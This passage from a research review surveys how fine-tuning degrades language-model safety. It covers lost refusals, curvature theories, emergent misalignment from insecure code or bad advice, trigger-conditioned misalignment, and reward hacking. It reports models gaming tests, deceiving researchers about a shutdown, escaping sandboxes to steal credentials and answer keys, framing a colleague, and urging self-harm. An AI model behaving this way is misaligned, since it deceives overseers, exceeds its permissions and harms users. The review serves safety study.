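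Fine-tuning on harmless data can also disturb a response's first tokens. Chat models often open with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas task data usually goes straight to the answer. This mismatch produces large gradients on the first tokens, and Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting updates also disrupt the openings of refusals. When Llama-2 was fine-tuned on dialogue summaries, its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.1% within ten steps, and then only to 25.5% after more than 600. In a separate experiment, Qi and colleagues penalised changes to the first five tokens much more heavily than changes to later tokens. The attack success rate ended at 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and the summaries were almost as good.

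*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the concentration in early tokens to the training objective, which gives those tokens stronger gradients because they influence every later prediction. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) looks at which tokens matter as well as where they occur, and identifies the 50 whose probabilities on harmful questions differ most between the aligned and pretrained versions of Qwen2.5-7B. But *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signal of harm gets stronger further into a response, even if the model rarely acts on it there, and that researchers can read the signal by inserting the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The concentration in early tokens is also avoidable. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess a request before deciding how to respond, and most of its divergence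 from the unaligned model occurs around that decision.

### Conflicting gradients

A second explanation is gradient conflict, the case in Ren and colleagues' formula where learning one response makes another less likely. The responses in ordinary instruction data all comply with the request, so training on them can make refusals less likely while still exercising the model's knowledge.

To test this, Jesson Wang and colleagues took 100 harmless Alpaca examples, rewrote each prompt in four ways that made a refusal increasingly likely, and kept the original answers. Before training, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the prompts in the four sets. The more often it refused a set's prompts, the more its safety fell after training on that set. Training on the original prompts hardly changed its harm score. This is good evidence that conflict can cause the damage.

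Guo and colleagues argue that conflict with safety isn't the main cause. They used the rankings from He and colleagues and from Guan and colleagues to select the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least, then trained Llama on them. The table gives attack success rates.

| Starting model | Random examples | Least conflict, He ranking | Least conflict, Guan ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
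| Llama, 256 safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

The paper's introduction says that low-conflict and random examples do comparable damage, and a later passage says the same of high-conflict examples but gives no figures for them. The table doesn't support the introduction's claim, since low-conflict examples did less damage than random ones in five of the six comparisons, by as much as 29 points. They still pushed every model above 50%, so avoiding conflict at the start of training is not enough to protect refusals. Both rankings use gradients from before training, and examples that don't conflict with refusals at first may do so later.

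### Steep and flat directions

To compare the damage done by different weight changes, researchers use the Fisher information matrix. It records how strongly a small change of weights in each direction alters the model's output probabilities:

$$F=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\;\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)^{\top}\right]$$

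The formula averages over prompts $x$ and over answers $y$ that the model itself generates. To study refusals, one uses harmful requests as the prompts. As Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) explain in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, $F$ is the curvature of the KL divergence between the original model and a slightly changed one. The divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can't be negative, so its slope at that point is zero and the squared term is the first that counts. For a small weight change $d$,

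$$\text{damage}\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,d^{\top}Fd$$

A step of 0.1 along a direction with curvature 100 raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. The same step along a direction with curvature 1 raises it by 0.005. Training could therefore remove a model's refusals and leave its knowledge intact if it moved the model a short way along directions where the curvature is high for refusals and fairly low for everything else.

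It isn't obvious why training on recipes or summaries would move a model's weights in the directions that affect refusals. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) first work out what would happen if training moved the weights at random. Suppose a model has a billion weights and refusals are sensitive to 1,000 directions, each with curvature 100. On average, a random step puts only a millionth of its squared length into those directions. A random step of length 0.1 would raise the loss on refusals by an average of 0.0000005, a millionth of the increase from a step of the same length along one of those directions.

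### How curvature bends training

Fine-tuning isn't random, and its direction changes as it proceeds. Springer and colleagues show that it can start out at right angles to the sensitive directions and still turn into them. An invented example with two weights shows how. Let $a$ be a weight that helps with the new task and $b$ a weight that refusals depend on. Both start at zero, and the fine-tuning loss is $-a-ab$. At first, changing $b$ has no effect on the loss, so training moves only $a$. Once $a$ has grown, raising $b$ lowers the loss too, and training begins to push it. After a short time $t$, $a$ is about $t$ and $b$ is about $t^2/2$. If refusals have curvature 100 along $b$, the damage is

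$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 100\times\left(\tfrac{t^2}{2}\right)^2=12.5\,t^4$$

That is 0.00125 at $t=0.1$ and 0.02 at $t=0.2$. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

The general theory likewise assumes that a few directions hold nearly all of the curvature for refusals and that the first gradient has almost no component along them. It also assumes that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss then turns training toward these directions, which Springer and colleagues call curvature coupling. Under these conditions, drift in the sensitive directions grows as time squared and damage as time to the fourth power. If the data pushes along the sensitive directions from the start, drift grows in proportion to time and damage as time squared, so doubling the training multiplies the damage by four. Openly harmful data seems to work this way. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.1-8B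 on ten harmful examples directly changed the directions the model used for refusals.

Springer and colleagues call the damage inevitable, but it is inevitable only if curvature coupling exists, and they did not measure it because the calculation is too expensive. The theory also treats training as a smooth, continuous movement close to the original model, and in its simplest form assumes that this model's refusals were perfect. (An appendix replaces the assumption of perfection with a weaker one.)

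The proof of the fourth-power law also has a gap. The damage formula is approximate, with an error that can grow as $t^3$, and the proof subtracts this error from its lower bound on the damage. At $t=0.1$, $t^3$ is ten times $t^4$, so the bound can be negative for short training times. For long ones, the approximation fails. The law may still be right, since a KL divergence can't be negative and this rules out some of the possible errors, but the published proof doesn't establish it.

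The experiments test only part of the theory. Springer and colleagues estimated Fisher matrices for Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B from 100 safe answers and found a few steep directions and many nearly flat ones, as the theory requires. Some of that pattern was guaranteed, because a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 directions with any curvature. The experiments also didn't compare refusals with another ability.

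They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and used $d^{\top}Fd$ to score how far each weight change moved along the steep directions. When they trained all the weights, the score separated bad advice and openly harmful answers from ordinary data such as dialogue summaries. It did not clearly separate out the 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues' gradient method selects, although these raised Llama's harm score from 1.11 to 3.70 on a five-point scale. No other dataset of harmless answers did as much damage as bad advice, so the score failed in the case that is most important for the theory to explain. It also failed to track harm with LoRA. Because the score is calculated from the finished weight change, it can't rate a dataset until someone has trained on it, although the paper presents it as a way to assess risk in advance.

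Springer and colleagues did not test the timing, but other experiments provide some evidence. When Xiao Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the model's weights at first moved quickly in the dangerous direction, while its safety rating slipped only from about 5 to 4. Most of the fall came later, as the movement slowed. Damage that grows faster than distance fits the theory, but the theory also predicts that drift should speed up, not slow down. The dangerous direction may, however, differ from the steep Fisher directions. Llama-2's jump to 22.1% within ten steps also leaves little time for a slow start.

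### The last layers

Guo and colleagues also use Fisher information, but they look at where in the model curvature changes. In their starting model, the steepest direction in each block of weights accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. Extra safety training then reduced sharpness, the curvature along the steepest direction, about a hundredfold in most layers. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, sharpness fell further in the middle layers, but sharpness for refusals rose 11.2-fold in one of the last layer's weight matrices. In a model trained on science questions, the same 100 examples raised sharpness for those questions only 1.2-fold.

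One study concludes that the fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests but no longer turns that detection into a refusal. To check this, the researchers decoded the activations at every layer as if it were the last. In the damaged model, the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores of compliant words rose earlier and higher, so the model complied.

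They also used activation patching, which copies an activation from one model into another to see what it controls. Copying the last layer's activation from the safe model into the damaged one, at the point where the reply begins, restored 96.9% of the difference in how strongly the two models favoured refusal. But the last layer's activation almost completely determines the next token, so copying it should restore nearly all of the difference, whatever caused the damage. Copying from earlier layers had less effect, which is more informative because it suggests that much of the damage arises in the later layers.

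Guo and colleagues' other evidence is that refusals come back easily. Ten safety examples returned the attack success rate to 0% after training on 100 Alpaca examples had raised it. Without any change to the weights, starting the reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. But Qi and colleagues got a similar result from a pretrained model with no safety training, so the phrase's effect isn't evidence that anything from safety training survived. The decoded activations are better evidence of that.

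### Can both accounts be right?

Springer and colleagues place alignment in steep directions, while Guo and colleagues find that safety training flattens them. Part of the disagreement may arise because both teams calculated gradients for fixed target answers instead of answers sampled from the model. Kunstner and colleagues call the resulting measure the empirical Fisher and warn that it may not measure curvature.

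| Probability of refusing | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.9801 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

The true curvature is the same at 1% and 99%, but the empirical value is 9,801 times larger at 1% than at 99%. Teaching a model to refuse can therefore make it look flatter, and losing the refusals can make it look sharper again. This effect may account for some of what Guo and colleagues measured, but probably not all of it, because it doesn't explain why the middle layers kept flattening while refusals collapsed.

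The two accounts are compatible even if the flattening is real. Springer and colleagues' account requires a few directions to be much steeper than the rest, and dividing every curvature by 100 would leave the same directions steepest. But the earlier step would then increase the loss by 0.005 instead of 0.5. A collapse within 25 steps would require a much larger movement, or curvature that rises again during training, as Guo and colleagues report for the last layer. Springer and colleagues' formulas assume that curvature stays near its starting value, so they could describe only the beginning of such a collapse.

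The two accounts lead to different predictions. If Springer and colleagues are right, data with no initial conflict will still damage refusals after a delay, and shielding a fixed set of directions will eventually fail. Low-conflict examples did damage Llama, which fits this account, although nobody measured the delay. If Guo and colleagues are right, protecting the last layers should preserve most refusals. Neither team ran the simple test of freezing those layers during harmless fine-tuning. On Springer and colleagues' account, refusals could still weaken, because curvature coupling could damage them through the earlier layers.

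Both accounts also require that some directions matter more for refusals than for skills. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models and found none (*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*). They identified the main directions in which alignment had changed the weights, then fine-tuned the models on either mathematics or harmful answers and kept only the part of the new change that lay along those directions. Compared with keeping the part along random directions, this made the models trained on mathematics better at it and the models trained on harmful answers more harmful. When they trained on a mixture of the two and removed the part along the alignment directions, mathematical ability and harmfulness fell together.

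Ponkshe and colleagues studied the directions of largest past change, which aren't necessarily the steepest Fisher directions, so their result doesn't refute either account. But if the steep directions matter for skills as well as refusals, steepness alone can't explain why refusals fail first. Something else would have to explain it, such as the dependence of refusals on a few opening words, or ordinary data constantly training a model to answer and never to refuse.

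## Narrowly harmful data that makes a model misaligned in general

A model that has lost its refusals helps people who ask for something harmful, but it can still behave well toward everyone else. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, the model gives hostile or dangerous answers to ordinary questions. Before publishing, the researchers who discovered this surveyed experts, who had not expected it.

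### The insecure-code experiment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples. In each one, a user who seemed to be a novice asked for simple Python code, and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. The researchers removed comments and suspicious variable names so that no wording in the examples marked the code as insecure.

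Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press summary of the version published in Nature in January 2026, reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, while the original rarely did. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others expressed admiration for Nazis or gave advice that could injure the person asking. The behavior was inconsistent, and the model often answered the same question normally.

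The 20% figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked after seeing some results, because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions they had preregistered, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. The lower figure is the better guide to how GPT-4o would answer a question that nobody had picked for its interesting answers. In the *Peer Review File* that Nature published with the paper, a referee noted that the other models reached only about 3% or less on the preregistered questions. Betley and colleagues replied with results for GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, which gave misaligned answers much more often than GPT-4o.

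Betley and colleagues trained several comparison models to find out what caused the effect. A model trained on secure code gave practically no misaligned answers, so coding data in general wasn't responsible. Neither did a model trained on the same insecure code with requests in which the user asked for insecure code and gave a reason, such as a computer security class. Since the code itself was the same, they concluded that the apparent intention behind it mattered.

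One of the referees doubted this, because requests that mention a class might act as a strong cue, and the model might learn to behave badly only where the cue appears. Later work by some of the same researchers supports the referee. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the security-class data and found significant misalignment when the test questions also mentioned an educational purpose. At least in GPT-4.1, then, the class requests had confined the damage to certain prompts, which the original test did not include.

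The same referee argued that the result was unsurprising, because earlier research had found a single direction in a model's activations that controls refusal, and narrow training data could easily disturb it. But the loss of refusals can't explain emergent misalignment, since either change can evidently happen without the other. The insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests, and a model that Betley and colleagues had trained to accept harmful requests gave almost no misaligned answers to neutral questions.

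In another version of the experiment, the training data contained insecure code only when the request included a particular trigger. The resulting model was misaligned only when the trigger was present, so someone who didn't know the trigger would have seen nothing wrong.

Data that contains no code can also have this effect. Betley and colleagues told a model to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers. Its continuations included many numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. They then deleted the instruction and trained another model on the sequences. The second model gave misaligned answers, though mainly when the question had a format similar to the training data. Sequences produced without the evil instruction did not have this effect.

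Fine-tuning can also teach this general misalignment to a model that has had no alignment training. In a talk also called *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans, who led the research, reported that pretrained models became even more misaligned than chat models under the same test. The test asked for answers inside a code template, because otherwise the pretrained models replied to everything with code. The template made the test resemble the training data, but many of the answers had nothing to do with security. In one, the model told a bored user to go and hurt themselves.

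### Bad advice in plain language

Insecure code is poorly suited to studying the effect in open models. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was the most affected of the open models that Betley and colleagues tested, but it gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time and incoherent ones 33% of the time. The ordinary chat version of the same model showed no effect.

Turner and colleagues (2025) got a much clearer result with text. They had GPT-4o write three datasets of harmful replies to innocent questions, one of bad medical advice, one of risky financial advice and one of encouragement to take up dangerous sports. After training on one of these, Qwen2.5-32B gave misaligned answers to the same eight questions 18 to 39% of the time, and more than 99% of its answers were coherent. They tested nine Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and every dataset misaligned every model to some degree.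 A Llama model with only one billion weights reached 9%. The Gemma models were harder to misalign. When Turner and colleagues trained all the weights of Gemma-3-12B, it needed three passes through the data to reach 10%.

LoRA's restrictions on training didn't cause the misalignment, since training all the weights of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model also produced it, in up to 36% of answers. Even a rank-1 LoRA addition to a single weight matrix in that model produced misalignment in 9.5% of answers with the sports data, 16% with the medical data and 21.5% with the financial data.

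Turner and colleagues checked whether these answers just repeated the training subject, using judges that scored how much each answer was about sport, medicine, finance or code. About 90% of the sports model's misaligned answers weren't about sport, and the medical data didn't push answers toward medicine. Money came up often in all the models' answers because it is a natural topic for several of the eight questions.

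Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law and security. Betley and colleagues wrote in their reply to referees that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 48% of the time after the medical data, 40% after the legal data and 51% after the security data. Insecure code was about as damaging to GPT-4.1, at 48%. For Qwen3-32B, the rates after the three advice datasets were 18%, 5% and 14%, and Schreiber and Goldstein report a rate of 0% after insecure code.

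Qwen3-32B can write out its reasoning before it answers. Chua and colleagues turned the reasoning off during training and back on for the test, but the model still gave misaligned answers. Some of the reasoning openly described the misconduct. In an example from Evans, the researchers told a model that they were going to shut it down. The model offered them a command that it apparently expected not to work, and its written reasoning included the plan to deceive them.

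More recent experiments suggest that bad advice on nearly any subject can make a model misaligned in general. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), OLMo 3 7B was trained on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, and then gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time on a 44-question test. The rate was highest on questions about safety and harm, which were closest to the training data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%.

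The evidence is less clear on whether bad advice does more damage when it is subtle. The *Peer Review File* cites OpenAI experiments in which subtle errors misaligned models slightly more than obvious ones, and Ouyang and Jin found the same with finance and law. But Turner and colleagues found that a worse version of their medical data, which might tell someone to eat a rusty nail instead of wrongly recommending iron supplements, misaligned models considerably more. That advice is more obviously wrong and more dangerous, so severity may matter more than subtlety, but none of these comparisons varied the two separately.

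### How much harmful data it takes

Except in the trigger version, every example in the datasets above was bad. A company is more likely to have a small share of bad examples in an otherwise decent dataset. In the OpenAI experiments, misalignment appeared once 25% of a medical dataset was bad, while insecure code had to make up 75% of its dataset. With Ouyang and Jin's finance and law data, misalignment appeared only when more than half of the examples were bad.

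Ordinary chat data seems to suppress the effect particularly well. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, on each of Turner and colleagues' three datasets, mixed half and half with ordinary conversations. Only one of the six combinations, Qwen3-8B with financial advice, showed significant misalignment, at 18%.

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of insecure code and helpful chat replies. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the eight questions less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 no more than about 2%. They then added an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data but is otherwise harmless. With this instruction, GPT-4o's rate was 25.0% after training on 90% insecure code and 22.3% even with only 20%. The corresponding rates for GPT-4.1 were 43.3%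 and 31.2%.

So a low rate after training on mixed data may mean only that the questions don't look like the bad part of the data. In another of their experiments, a fifth of the examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were normal recipes without fish. GPT-4o trained on this data gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt came from a user bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

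### Training that rewards cheating

Examples of cheating can easily get into a dataset by accident, which seldom happens with harmful advice. This kind of cheating, called reward hacking, means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for instance by altering the tests that check a program. Taylor and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning on short conversations in which the assistant games the scoring of harmless tasks. Some of the models became misaligned in other ways, but according to Schreiber and Goldstein the effect was weak or absent in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B.

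MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied cheating that a model learns during reinforcement learning, where the model produces the bad examples itself. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat and then trained it in real programming environments. In one version the hints were in the prompt, and in another the model had learned about the cheats from invented documents, such as fake blog posts. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also did badly on six tests of other misconduct, covering sabotage, cooperation with malicious people and pretending to be aligned.

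*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with open models and training environments because Anthropic's are private. It used four models with between 7 and 120 billion parameters. All four learned to cheat under most settings with hints in the prompt, but only the two OLMo models did with invented documents.

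The resulting misalignment varied widely between tests. In the OLMo models that had learned about cheating from documents, the combined score over the six tests was between 5.7 and 12.8%. Most of that came from a single test, which gives the model a chance to frame a colleague. One 7-billion-weight model framed the colleague 65% of the time, and a second run of the same training gave 39%. On questions like the original eight, the rates were only 2.1 to 3.5%. Part of the rise may not be due to cheating, because in two of the four models the documents had already increased misalignment before any reinforcement learning.

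*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an independent replication, averaged over four or five runs per setting, in which models that learned to cheat also became more misaligned. But when Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B learned to cheat in a more varied set of coding environments, without hints or documents, they did no worse on the six tests than before. Both models do become misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on narrowly bad examples. Cheating that a model discovers for itself may be less likely to cause broader misalignment, or the hints and documents in the earlier experiments may have led models to associate cheating with bad character.

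A larger experiment at Anthropic suggests that misalignment can also spread in a different way. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Richard Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 real training environments that they knew to be open to cheating. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never carried out unauthorised attacks. But when a test had no obvious grader and misconduct would earn nothing, the trained model appeared aligned. This severe misconduct in pursuit of a score has little in common with telling a bored user to hurt themselves, and the eight original questions would probably not detect it.

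### Why the rates are hard to compare

The table collects the main rates for supervised fine-tuning on harmful data, together with one set for reinforcement learning.

| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | GPT-4o | about 20% | 8, chosen afterwards |
| Insecure code | GPT-4o | 6% | 48, preregistered |
| Insecure code | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 6% | the same 8 |
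| Bad medical, financial or sports advice | Qwen2.5-32B | 18–39% | the same 8 |
| The same three datasets | Llama-3.2-1B | up to 9% | the same 8 |
| Bad medical, legal or security advice | GPT-4.1 | 40–51% | Chua and colleagues' test |
| The same three datasets | Qwen3-32B | 5–18% | Chua and colleagues' test, with reasoning |
| Wrong advice on cars, careers or education | OLMo 3 7B | over 40% | 44 |
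| Cheating on coding tasks, learned from documents | OLMo 3 7B and 32B | 2.1–3.5% | similar to the original 8 |

Comparisons are safest between rows with the same questions. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Qwen2.5-32B answered the same eight questions, so text advice seems to misalign Qwen models more than insecure code does. We can't conclude that OLMo 3 7B is more easily misaligned than GPT-4o, because the training data, questions and judges all differed. The two GPT-4o rows come from the same experiment and differ by a factor of three.

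Reported figures can differ even for the same experiment. The 18% for Qwen3-32B after fine-tuning on medical advice comes from the reply to Nature's referees, but Schreiber and Goldstein cite the same paper for about 42%. The two figures may come from different tests in that paper.

### Twelve open models, with a control for each

Schreiber and Goldstein tested how widely the insecure-code result holds, using GPT-4o and 12 open models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families, with 4 to 671 billion weights. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and did this twice for the open models, with different random seeds. The training used LoRA and made one pass through 5,400 examples.

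Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 sentence openings for the models to complete, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each completion from 0 to 10, with 10 for fully aligned. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed that sentence by ending the friendship after it was fine-tuned on secure code, but wrote about tracking the person down with a gun after it was fine-tuned on insecure code. They counted a model as emergently misaligned only if the copy fine-tuned on insecure code scored significantly worse than the copy fine-tuned on secure code. This comparison excludes any loss of alignment that comes from coding data in general.

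GPT-4o showed the effect again. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it with both seeds, and both have more than 200 billion weights. Three others showed it with one seed. The remaining seven didn't show it at all. (The text says six, but the paper's own table lists seven.)

They also tested checkpoints to find the last one that was not yet significantly worse than the secure-code control. The next table gives the gap between the two copies at the end of training, the last safe step out of 40, and the share of the insecure-code skill the model had learned by that step. An asterisk marks gaps that were not statistically significant.

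| Model | Final gap, first seed | Final gap, second seed | Last safe step | Skill learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | 3.06 | 4.42 | 8 and 8 | 93.3% and 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | 24 and 12 | 96.6% and 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99* | 2.06 | 28 | 87.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (671B) | 1.34* | 2.29 | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34* | 1.00 | 32 | 100% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the skill before the misalignment became significant. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping at the last safe step kept at least 90% of the skill. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment comes from overtraining and that early stopping eliminates it. They couldn't access GPT-4o's checkpoints through OpenAI's service, so they cut its learning rate to 3% of the default. That reduced the gap from 2.38 points to 0.56 and kept 97.7% of task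 performance.

The effect appeared late relative to the skill, but it could still appear early in training. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the worst affected model, it appeared after step 8, a fifth of the way through a single pass over the data. A checkpoint counted as "safe" if its gap was not statistically significant, so a safe checkpoint could still have a gap. Gaps of 0.99 in Llama and 1.34 in the DeepSeek base model counted as no effect, while a gap of 1.00 in Qwen3-30B-Base counted as an effect, presumably because some models' scores varied more than others'.

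Evans describes a more gradual process. He tracked the probability that a model assigned to misaligned answers and found a gap between the insecure-code and secure-code models very early in training. The two findings are compatible, since a misaligned answer can become several times more probable and still be too rare to show up in a sample of completions. In that case, early stopping limits the misalignment but doesn't prevent it.

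The overtraining explanation also has a problem. If the misalignment came from continued training after the model had mastered the task, more passes over the data should have made it worse, but Betley and colleagues told Nature's referees that training for several passes did not increase it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also weighs against the explanation. It tried several learning schedules on one narrow dataset and found no run with clearly better general alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This doesn't contradict the result with GPT-4o's lower learning rate, because a model can write insecure code nearly as often as before and still have a higher loss.

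Early stopping also has practical limits. The skill in these experiments is writing insecure code, so a model that keeps 93% of it is still dangerous for programming. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B did about as badly as the fully trained one, though DeepSeek-V3.1 did no worse than its secure-code control. Another problem was truthfulness, which fell in 13 runs, about twice as many as showed general misalignment. In two of those runs, it fell before the model had learned more than 6% of the skill.

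### Small models and large ones

Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect with both seeds only in models above 200 billion weights, while Turner and colleagues found it in a model with half a billion. The main reason for the difference is that the first result came from training on code and the second from training on text. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 became misaligned. Early stopping no longer helped much, because the models became misaligned after learning an average of 38.6% of the task, and none could stay aligned while keeping 90% of it. Turner and colleagues needed text because insecure code had no effect on the ordinary Qwen chat model. The two studies therefore broadly agree on both kinds of data.

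Schreiber and Goldstein are cautious about the medical result because several of their test sentences concern harm and safety, as does bad medical advice. Some of the measured misalignment could therefore be the trained behavior itself. This is a fair concern about their test, but the overlap can't explain all the misalignment in Turner and colleagues' models, whose misaligned answers were often about unrelated topics.

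The studies' different measures also make small models look different. Turner and colleagues report the share of answers that score below a fixed threshold, while Schreiber and Goldstein report the difference between two average scores. Suppose 9% of a small model's answers fall from 9 points to 1 and the rest don't change. Turner and colleagues would report this model as 9% misaligned, but its average would drop by 0.72 points, less than twice a gap that Schreiber and Goldstein counted as no effect. At 6%, the rate insecure code produced in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the same drop in scores would lower the average by only 0.48 points.

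Turner and colleagues also used different questions. They used the eight that had produced striking answers in GPT-4o, which probably give higher rates than a broad set of sentence openings would. GPT-4o's rate was 20% on those eight and 6% on questions fixed in advance. If the same ratio held for Llama-3.2-1B, its 9% would be under 3% on the questions fixed in advance.

Misalignment is less clearly linked to model size than to the kind of data. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between the number of weights and the damage from insecure code, and 0.90 for medical advice. The correlation for insecure code depends mostly on the few models above 200 billion weights, including GPT-4o, whose size is an outside estimate. Turner and colleagues found a weak trend in the same direction, except in Gemma. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found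 no clear relationship in eight open models with 4 to 70 billion weights, which scored 0.00 on the original eight questions after training on insecure code. These models were all well below 200 billion weights, so the study couldn't test for a threshold there. Bad advice has no such threshold, so a company that fine-tunes a 7-billion-weight model on it has no reason to expect the model's size to prevent misalignment.

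## Why a narrow harmful lesson spreads

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or about everything. Both lessons produce the same answers to the training questions, and therefore the same fine-tuning loss, yet models tend to learn much of the general lesson. Some researchers think fine-tuning strengthens a malicious character that the model learned in pretraining. Others think the general lesson is easier to learn, or that fine-tuning weakens the good behavior that alignment training added.

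### A character from pretraining

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a team at OpenAI studied what fine-tuning on bad advice had changed inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Each direction, called a feature, tends to be active in one kind of text, so researchers can work out roughly what it represents by reading the passages where it is most active.

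This autoencoder had 2.1 million features, learned from GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. The team ran 44 test questions through GPT-4o and nine misaligned versions of it, and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most in the misaligned versions. They then steered the model with each feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations at every token. Adding one of the ten features with the strongest effect made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better.

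The most powerful of the ten features was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreak prompts that tell a chatbot to play a role. The team called it the toxic persona feature. Several others were active on sarcasm, including long passages of bad advice written as a joke. The team proposes that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of writer, some of them malicious. Strengthening the imitation of a malicious writer makes bad medical advice more probable, which lowers the loss, but it also changes the model's answers to other questions.

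A reinforcement learning experiment gave some support to this. The team trained o3-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The reward was only a number, so the model couldn't have copied a villain's manner from it, but the model still became misaligned. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona.

The toxic persona feature also became noticeably more active when only 5% of a dataset was bad. Misaligned answers appeared only at much higher shares, so the character may gain strength well before it shows in a model's answers.

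Misalignment was also quick to undo. When the team fine-tuned the insecure-code version of GPT-4o on secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned after 35 steps. (At four examples per step, that is 140 examples, though the paper gives 120 in one place and 200 in another.) Correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced the rate to 0.5%. So few examples can't have taught the model good conduct from scratch. Most of it must have survived the training on insecure code, much as refusals survived in the models that Guo and colleagues repaired with ten safety examples.

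Further training on good data may repair a model less completely than it seems to. Dubiński and colleagues gave models trained on insecure code up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest chat. The models then passed the standard tests, but still gave misaligned answers when the prompt asked for a Python string. The researchers suggest that a model can learn "conditional personas", which appear only with certain cues.

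A single character is also probably not responsible. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more crimes but didn't increase its factual errors, whereas steering it with a satire feature did increase them. No fine-tuned model behaved quite like a model steered with a single feature. Domingues and colleagues found similar variety when they fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misconduct, such as deception and discrimination. They compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the original eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind of misconduct, on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the worst possible result.

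### Directions that exist before fine-tuning

The OpenAI team chose its features by looking at models that were already misaligned. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, instead chose directions in a chat model, Qwen2.5-14B, before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the model on each response in a set twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The response was the same both times, so the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker.

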